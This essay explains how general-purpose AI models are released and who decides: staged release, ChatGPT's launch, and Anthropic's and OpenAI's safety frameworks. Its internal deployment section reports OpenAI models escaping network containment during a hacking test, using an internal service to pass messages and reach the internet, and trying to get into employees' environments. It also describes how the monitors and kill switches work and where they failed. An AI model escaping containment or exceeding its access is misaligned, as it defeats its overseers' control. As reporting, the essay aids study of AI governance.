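# How general-purpose AI models are released, and who decides which harms must be addressed first

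## What does releasing a general-purpose AI model involve, and how did wide release become normal?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about medicines, and it may be used in a search engine and a bank's help desk at the same time. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and first makes it available, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta in the United States, or DeepSeek in China.

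Deployment means making a model available for use. It usually starts with internal deployment, in which the developer's staff and systems use the model before the public can, or without the public ever getting access. In a limited release, the developer gives access to a chosen group, often as a step towards wide release, which opens the model to the general public through an app, a paid interface or a download.

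For years no outside body set rules for any of these steps, so the companies and research groups that built the systems largely decided for themselves how to release them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, wrote that there was no overarching standard for responsible release and no organisation to write one.

### The parts of a release decision

What people call "the release decision" is several decisions: whether to release the model, to whom, in what form, when, with which safeguards, and with how much remaining risk. The form matters most because it limits what the developer can do about everything else later.

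Irene Solaiman, who worked on releases at OpenAI before joining the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged the release options into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table below leaves out one of them, staged release, because it is about timing and can be combined with several of the others.

| Form of access | What an outsider gets | What the developer can still change | Example |
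|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Hosted | A website or app for typing in requests and reading the results | The model, its filters, who may log in | ChatGPT |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection through which other software sends requests to the model | The same, plus approval of each customer | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable weights | A copy of the model to run and alter | Future versions only | Meta's OPT-175B |
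| Fully open | The weights plus training data, code and documentation | Future versions only | BLOOM |

A model's weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights outsiders can download, so its release is permanent.

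Solaiman describes a trade-off between open and closed release. Outside researchers can audit an open system far better than a closed one, and openness keeps a few rich companies from holding all the power over the technology. But the more open the system, the harder it is to control the risks. A company that serves the model from its own computers can watch for suspicious activity, slow down heavy users and cut people off, but it can't do any of this with copies that other people run on their own computers.

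Restricting a download to approved researchers does not fully solve the problem either, because they can pass the file on and the developer may never find out. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted service and later as a download. The weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release. Solaiman still considers access restrictions useful because they make sharing somewhat harder.

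Developers must also decide how long to wait between release stages, and they can use that time to look for misuse and study possible harms. There is no standard length for the wait. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, often months, and sometimes years.

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Examples are refusal training (which teaches a model to decline certain requests), filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on access. Safeguards depend on the form of release, because a person who has downloaded a model can weaken or remove many of them.

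Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Releasing a model means accepting that risk, even if nobody has written down how large it is. Many frontier developers now publish a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to proceed. The framework may include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (for example, in helping a novice make a biological weapon) that trigger required safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the developer will accept. A model can cross a capability threshold and still stay within the risk threshold, provided the safeguards work.

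The evidence for such judgements comes mainly from pre-release testing, in which the developer, a government body or another outside party evaluates the model before wide release. The developer reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, which it publishes with the model. A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

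A collective choice is a decision made for a group through a process that its members have authorised and can contest. How the wide release of language models came about is a separate question from whether it was ever a collective choice.

### Why a general-purpose model is hard to clear

Suppose a company wants to sell an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The pump has one purpose, nurses use it on hospital wards, and engineers can write down most of the ways it might fail. Safety standards start from this kind of information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the standard stages of risk management. In the first stage, the organisation states what the system is for and where people will use it.

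A developer of a general-purpose model cannot fill in that line properly, because it can name some intended uses but customers will think of others. The same ability can also serve good and bad ends. A model that corrects grammar can improve a fraudster's emails. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk standards for AI date from before general-purpose models and suit systems with a narrow task. Methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and most organisations do not systematically list how people might misuse their systems. Anticipating misuse is difficult partly because a model has no fixed set of abilities to test. Its abilities depend on how the user phrases a request, which tools it can use and what other software it works with.

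Many harms also appear only after another company has put the model into a product or millions of people have started to rely on it. Solaiman points out that some of these effects may be undetectable before deployment and can be difficult to trace to one system afterwards. It can also be hard to decide what counts as harm. Sexual content may be acceptable in one culture and illegal in another, and a filter may be unable to tell a consensual image from a non-consensual one. Even when a test measures how often a model produces such material, someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

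The third difficulty is that published weights cannot be recalled. A car maker can recall cars with faulty brakes, and a developer that hosts its own model can quickly patch it or switch it off, but a developer that has published a model's weights can only ask people to stop using them. This is partly why *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) calls deployment a decisive moment. A company should find the dangerous failures beforehand, and not deploy the model if it cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

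If some harms show up only in use, testing before release won't find them, and a developer that waits for complete evidence will never release its model. Developers have mostly responded by releasing models gradually and watching what happens. OpenAI did this first, and most publicly, with its GPT-2 model.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a modest-sized research laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any piece of text for about a page. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but kept the full model, the training data and the training code private. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language on a large scale. It listed fake news articles, impersonation,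 automated abuse on social media, and spam.

In the announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not expect to keep the technology to itself, since other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the issue. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of such models, described the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

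What people now remember as a plan seems to have taken shape along the way. The February post does not use the phrase "staged release". It appears in an update from May 2019, when OpenAI published the next size up, and MIT Technology Review described this at the time as a revision of the company's stance. The sizes then came out as follows, by the count in the final report of Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*:

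- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: the full 1.5 billion

During those nine months OpenAI gave four university partners access to the larger versions, some of them under a legal agreement that barred commercial use. Researchers at Cornell studied how readily people believed the model's text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined what extremists could do with it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI's own staff watched online forums for signs of misuse and consulted other researchers, activists and companies that disinformation might target. OpenAI still made the decision at each stage.

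By November the findings on risk were mixed. OpenAI reported that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury group had shown that someone could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on a detector alone. OpenAI still released the full model because it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", other groups had already published larger models, and it wanted to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

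That absence of misuse may not have meant much, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They monitored public forums, where they found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The actors with the most skill and money, such as states, do not plan in public forums. The monitoring therefore gave fairly good evidence about amateurs but almost none about the people OpenAI considered most likely to have the means and the motive.

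Other groups followed the example for a while. According to a timeline that OpenAI published that August, Hugging Face held back a large conversational model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first kept the larger versions of GROVER, a similar system, private. Students reproduced GPT-2 independently. One in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

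The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but thought it had handled the matter badly, because hinting at dangers without backing them up carries its own risks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later warned that if a developer picks who gets early access, testers may fear losing it when they report something unflattering. The survey proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

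OpenAI changed how it released its models with GPT-3, the next and far larger model in the series. In June 2020 the company offered access through a programming interface, at first in a private test to which people had to apply, and kept the weights on its own servers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. First, selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used a download. Third, an interface would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas nobody can adjust access to an open model that turns out to be harmful.

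The safeguards changed along with the form of release. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI's staff reviewed it and asked how open-ended it was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI said it would cut off uses that caused harm, including harassment, spam and radicalisation. It considered applications especially open to misuse if they let anyone generate unlimited text from any request.

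Schuett and colleagues call this arrangement structured access: people can use and study the model, while the company checks who they are and can cut off their access. Large developers increasingly kept their models closed or behind interfaces in these years. Solaiman plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open and more powerful ones closed, especially at large companies. The open ones came mostly from groups such as EleutherAI whose purpose was openness.

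### November 2022: Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022, Meta's AI researchers put a language model called Galactica online for anyone to try. They had trained it on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and presented it as a tool to help scientists navigate an unmanageable volume of literature. Users quickly got it to produce fluent articles with false claims and invented references, and posted the results. Meta took the public demonstration down within three days, but the model's weights remained available to researchers, who could still run it themselves.

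Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had many of the same weaknesses. On the day of the launch, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, that it would sometimes comply with harmful instructions, and that its content filter would miss some harmful content and block some harmless content. The company offered the chatbot free as a "research preview" to collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. Users could enter a contest for the best reports of bad output, with prizes of up to $500 in credits. OpenAI described the launch as part of iterative deployment, its term for releasing systems in steps and using the lessons from each for the next.

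OpenAI had required customers using GPT-3's interface to justify an open-ended application before it went live. ChatGPT was itself an open-ended application, and anyone with an account could use it. OpenAI relied on refusal training, the content filter and the feedback button in place of the customer review.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected much of ChatGPT. Heaven, who interviewed several of its makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, described it as "a tease of a more polished version of a two-year-old technology". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that none of the staff had been very taken with it. According to an account quoted by Willison (2025), the company nearly didn't release it. OpenAI was still deciding whether to do so the night before the launch, according to a discussion in OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI*.

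Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pressed for the launch of ChatGPT, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of later press coverage. He reportedly wanted to get ahead of competitors and to see how people would use the tool in practice. The second motive is close to the reason OpenAI gave publicly. Some staff doubted that the product was ready.

According to a press report that Willison (2023) reproduces, the launch was so low-key that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise it had happened. Others had started a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The actual number passed a million within five days.

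OpenAI's board apparently did not know either. Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that oversaw the company. She left in November 2023, after she and others voted to remove Altman and he returned within days. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Brockman were also on the board, so "we" must mean the other directors. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that month. Business Insider quotes them as saying that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Their reply addresses how important the launch looked at the time but leaves open whether anyone told the board.

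The matter came up again in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its turn towards profit. Toner repeated in a video deposition that the board had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, quoting Business Insider, gives a slightly different account, in which Toner first heard of the launch when an employee asked another director whether the board was aware of it.

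Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time of the launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Neither witness is neutral, since Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But they agree that the release happened without communication with the board, and Toner had been saying so for two years before the trial. The judge dismissed Musk's claims following an advisory jury's verdict, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

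### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek R1

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch. 14% of American adults had tried it by March. Competitors moved quickly. Google, which had mostly kept its strongest language models internal, announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take, a remark that Schuett and colleagues cite as an example of commercial pressure on safety. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March.

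Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was quicker. On 7 February 2023 it began letting people from a waiting list use a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the launch as the start of a race in web search. Within days the chatbot had produced messages urging a New York Times reporter to leave his wife for it. Microsoft kept the chatbot running and, because it hosted the chatbot, could change how people were able to use it. It capped conversations at five exchanges, saying that very long ones confused the underlying model, and then raised the cap in steps.

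Later that month Meta offered researchers the weights of LLaMA, a new family of language models small enough for a well-equipped laboratory to run. It granted access case by case, under a non-commercial licence, and said these limits were meant to prevent misuse. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan and, as with Stable Diffusion, anyone could then get a copy.

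Meta still released the successor, Llama 2, openly in July 2023, letting nearly anyone download it, including businesses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models speed up innovation, and that they improve safety because more people can examine them and find faults. OpenAI had argued in 2020 that an interface was safer because the company could still change the terms of access. Both advantages are real, but the companies drew opposite conclusions about how to release a model.

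DeepSeek extended open release to models at or very near the frontier. The company, based in Hangzhou and funded by its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, published R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's best public model of that type. The licence let anyone use, alter and sell the model, and use its output to train other models. DeepSeek said it did this to support the research community. It also offered a free app, which a week later was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. In August 2025, OpenAI published open weights for a language model for the first time since GPT-2.

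### Use and release in 2026

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March 2026, according to BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), an interview with Nick Turley, who runs the product at OpenAI. By late 2026 more than a billion people were using AI in some form. A developer can now release a new model to a large share of these people on the first day, through an app already on their phones.

Yet limited release came back the same year for some of the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own software first. It cited a large improvement in the model's ability to break into computer systems.

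## Who inside a company decides to release a model?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, no AI company had published a safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) research blog. The frameworks differ a good deal, but METR (2025), a group that tests frontier models, listed internal and external oversight among their common elements.

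At Anthropic and OpenAI, whose procedures are the easiest to follow, senior executives make the final decision on releasing a model. The people around them give advice, receive reports and, in a few situations, must agree to the decision.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the risks of all its public models and some internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. Each report goes through four steps:

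1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough, and what Anthropic will develop or deploy on the strength of it.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

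The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, approves deployment decisions and settles questions about what the policy means. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, appoints some of the company's directors.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most new models come out between reports. If the company judges that a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. For smaller improvements in capability, the officer can apparently approve a release using existing assessments.

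The board therefore normally hears about a decision after the executives have made it. OpenAI's former directors described a worse case, in which they apparently got no notice of ChatGPT.

As an exception, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision. For example, Anthropic might want to release a model that could give real help to a weapons maker, on the grounds that a competitor's model already gives much the same help. Nobody is specifically assigned to decide whether the argument's role was "major". The officer generally interprets the policy, so the officer may end up deciding whether their own decision needs approval.

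Outside reviewers come in after the board. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. A model is "highly capable", roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have thirty days to comment publicly, but the executives have already approved it by then. Anthropic hopes to move the outside review ahead of the board's. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

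Employees can also act as a check. At least 200 of them see the complete report, and any of them can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

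### OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

The committee has more formal power than the advisory group. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. It also reported that the committee had reviewed the criteria and test results for the launch of o1, its first reasoning model. The committee is now part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

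OpenAI's framework has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too, even if the company never plans to release it.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, as it reported in *Path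 to Astra* (2026).

In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards were good enough for release. It began rolling out Astra within days, as Fortune (2026) reported, although only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

The public release came about four weeks after the "cannot rule out" statement. The Critical rating added to the work OpenAI had to do before the release but did not block it. OpenAI itself judged when that work was finished, and the word "sufficiently" set no numerical threshold for that judgment.

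### Who could stop the executives?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest comparison of how companies handle release decisions. The institute is a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it has its own position, but seven outside experts graded the nine companies. They used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before Anthropic's latest version and most of OpenAI's changes that year.

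The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Giving the group a veto would make its refusals harder to ignore, but it might add less independence than it seems to, because the group's members are also leaders at OpenAI.

The institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind "can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". Under the 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company sent plans for handling dangerous capabilities to internal councils, such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, for review and approval. That does not settle whether executives can release a model over a council's objection. The institute recommended clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

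Meta has also published a framework, and the institute credited it with more detail on how it identifies risks. But the institute also asked Meta to set up audits, and criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company publicly. Such contracts weaken employees' ability to act as a check on the company.

The institute found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no procedure for making deployment decisions when a model crosses a threshold. If testers found that a model was dangerous, nobody would have a defined duty to act. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had not published a full framework.

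For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Even under Anthropic's rules, nobody outside the executive team has a standing veto over releases. The board and the trust must approve a release only when marginal risk is central to the case for it. Directors can always dismiss a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to stop one release, and the dismissal may not last, as Sam Altman's quick return to OpenAI in 2023 shows.

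### Promises that depend on competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Many people took this to mean the company would pause if it could not make its next model safe enough, whatever its competitors were doing.

Williams and Freund found that the earlier versions already contained an escape clause from this promise. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

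In version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

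Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

| What Anthropic has good evidence of | What it promises | Does it have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | To reduce risk at least as well as they do | Yes, until it matches them |
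| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic has two competitors close behind it, and one of them has poor safeguards. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and its competitors are not all careful. Anthropic gives a similar situation as its reason for changing the policy. In such cases, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

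OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that AI companies face a collective action problem, in which each company acting alone leads to a worse result than all of them acting together. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

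Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons. Its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but they had moved slowly. And one of the highest security standards might be impossible for any company to meet alone.

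According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

In the Future of Life Institute's index, experts described the industry's retreat from pause pledges as a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided such pledges. The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

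Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. An actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will not get the same reaction. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

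After looking more closely, they became more positive. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They doubted the company would ever have paused, and thought relying on the escape clause would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. They therefore considered dropping the commitment openly the best of the three options.

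I find their reasoning on honesty convincing as far as it goes, but a promise that a company might break still has some use.

 

It gives employees and outsiders something specific to hold the company to. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer's pause leaves the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

### The decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview

Less than two months after rewriting its policy, Anthropic had to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser. It could write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run.

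None of the capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy covered hacking. The previous policy had kept cyber operations under "active assessment", but version 3.0 removed this, as Williams and Freund noted. Version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, did not restore it, but clarified that Anthropic might consider pausing development or deployment even when none of its promises about competitors applied. Anthropic therefore used its own judgement when it held Mythos Preview back because of its hacking ability.

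Anthropic had roughly three options. A wide release would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time. Keeping the model internal would not have protected anyone from the next developer's model, which might find the same flaws. Anthropic chose to release its model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing.

Anthropic chose the partners for the limited release. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on deployment, and the officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. But the policy contains no criteria for choosing who receives a limited release and no way for excluded organisations to appeal. Organisations on the list got a head start on attackers, while a small company that made hospital software, for example, would have had to wait if Anthropic had overlooked it. In 2021, researchers proposed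 a neutral board to choose early testers, which would have taken this choice away from the developer.

In June Anthropic released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public, and the US government ordered its suspension within days.

OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking, decided that Astra had crossed the highest level, and released it publicly within days with some functions restricted. Anthropic had no such threshold and kept Mythos Preview from the public. The comparison is rough, because the decisions came five months apart and the models had different safeguards, but it suggests that a company's written thresholds are a poor guide to how cautious it will be in a particular case.

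### Internal deployment

The first release decision is whether to deploy a model inside the company, and outsiders rarely see that decision. Internal deployment can also cause harm outside the company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The models used an internal service for storing software components as a message board, and reached the internet through the same service. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible, so a review just before public release would never have covered it.

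OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI also changed who can stop work in progress. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Monitoring on this scale uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

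On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes after that, but staff did not stop the job until two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reported. That is far longer than the August rule seems to allow, if the rule covered this alert. OpenAI's kill switch had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

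These pauses are relevant to Anthropic's argument for dropping its own commitment. OpenAI stopped important training twice within about three months, without any competitor agreeing to do the same, and released Astra in between. A leading company can evidently stop for a week or two and remain competitive. The pauses are little evidence of whether it could stop for a year, which a missing safeguard might require.

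OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out a fuller procedure. A model now passes through three stages, and both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before it moves to the next one:

- **Research:** The model trains and works in isolated environments with no live internet connection. A central system called Control Room can stop its output within 35 seconds of a halt order, whether or not researchers built a stop function into their own programs.
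- **Internal deployment:** Staff use the model for real work. It can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure.
- **External deployment:** The public or outside organisations get access. The most capable models also go through testing by outside parties first.

OpenAI describes the move from research to internal deployment as a major change in risk, because the model can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before that move, staff test whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replay records of past coding work to see how it behaves. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board's committee oversees it, according to 日本時事新聞.

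OpenAI had already introduced part of this for Astra. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, described in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* a mandatory test of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before broader internal deployment. In July the Future of Life Institute had asked the company to do roughly this, by evaluating the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards.

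A model that passes its tests can still cause trouble in use. When OpenAI redeployed one internal model, it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only incidents that OpenAI judged minor. In one of those, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' computing environments.

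OpenAI wants to move the checks even earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a distant goal and is still working on the rules.

In November OpenAI also named four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

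Anthropic mostly explains its internal deployments after they have begun. Its policy is to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research than any model it has publicly analysed. In later Risk Reports, the company reviews how it decided to deploy such models internally and whether the decision still seems reasonable. Although late, these publications give the public more information than it would otherwise have.

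OpenAI's new rules apply earlier, before staff get access to the model. OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause a suspicious training job themselves, but the Safety Advisory Group can still only make a recommendation about a release.

### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's stock-market listing

Companies acknowledge that commercial pressure affects safety work. Anthropic writes that such work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". OpenAI reported that its security improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that delays a popular model also gives up a lot of money. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra was so heavy when it came out that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

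At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, Siddiqui reported. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all these statements depended on other companies stopping too, and that no company had committed to pausing first.

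This is good evidence that companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure decided any particular release. OpenAI may have released Astra four weeks after its warning because it wanted the revenue, because it believed the safeguards worked, or both. An outsider would see the same events in each case.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and the effects are still conjecture. Holding back a model might become harder, because investors can see the lost sales and sell their shares. But a listed company can also face lawsuits if it misleads investors, so its executives might be more careful about claiming that a model is safe, and might promise less.

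Anthropic wrote version 3.4 of its policy before the listing and can change the policy again. The trust could object if a new version weakened the rules on releases, but the board only has to consult the trust.

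## Which harms can hold up a release, and which cannot?

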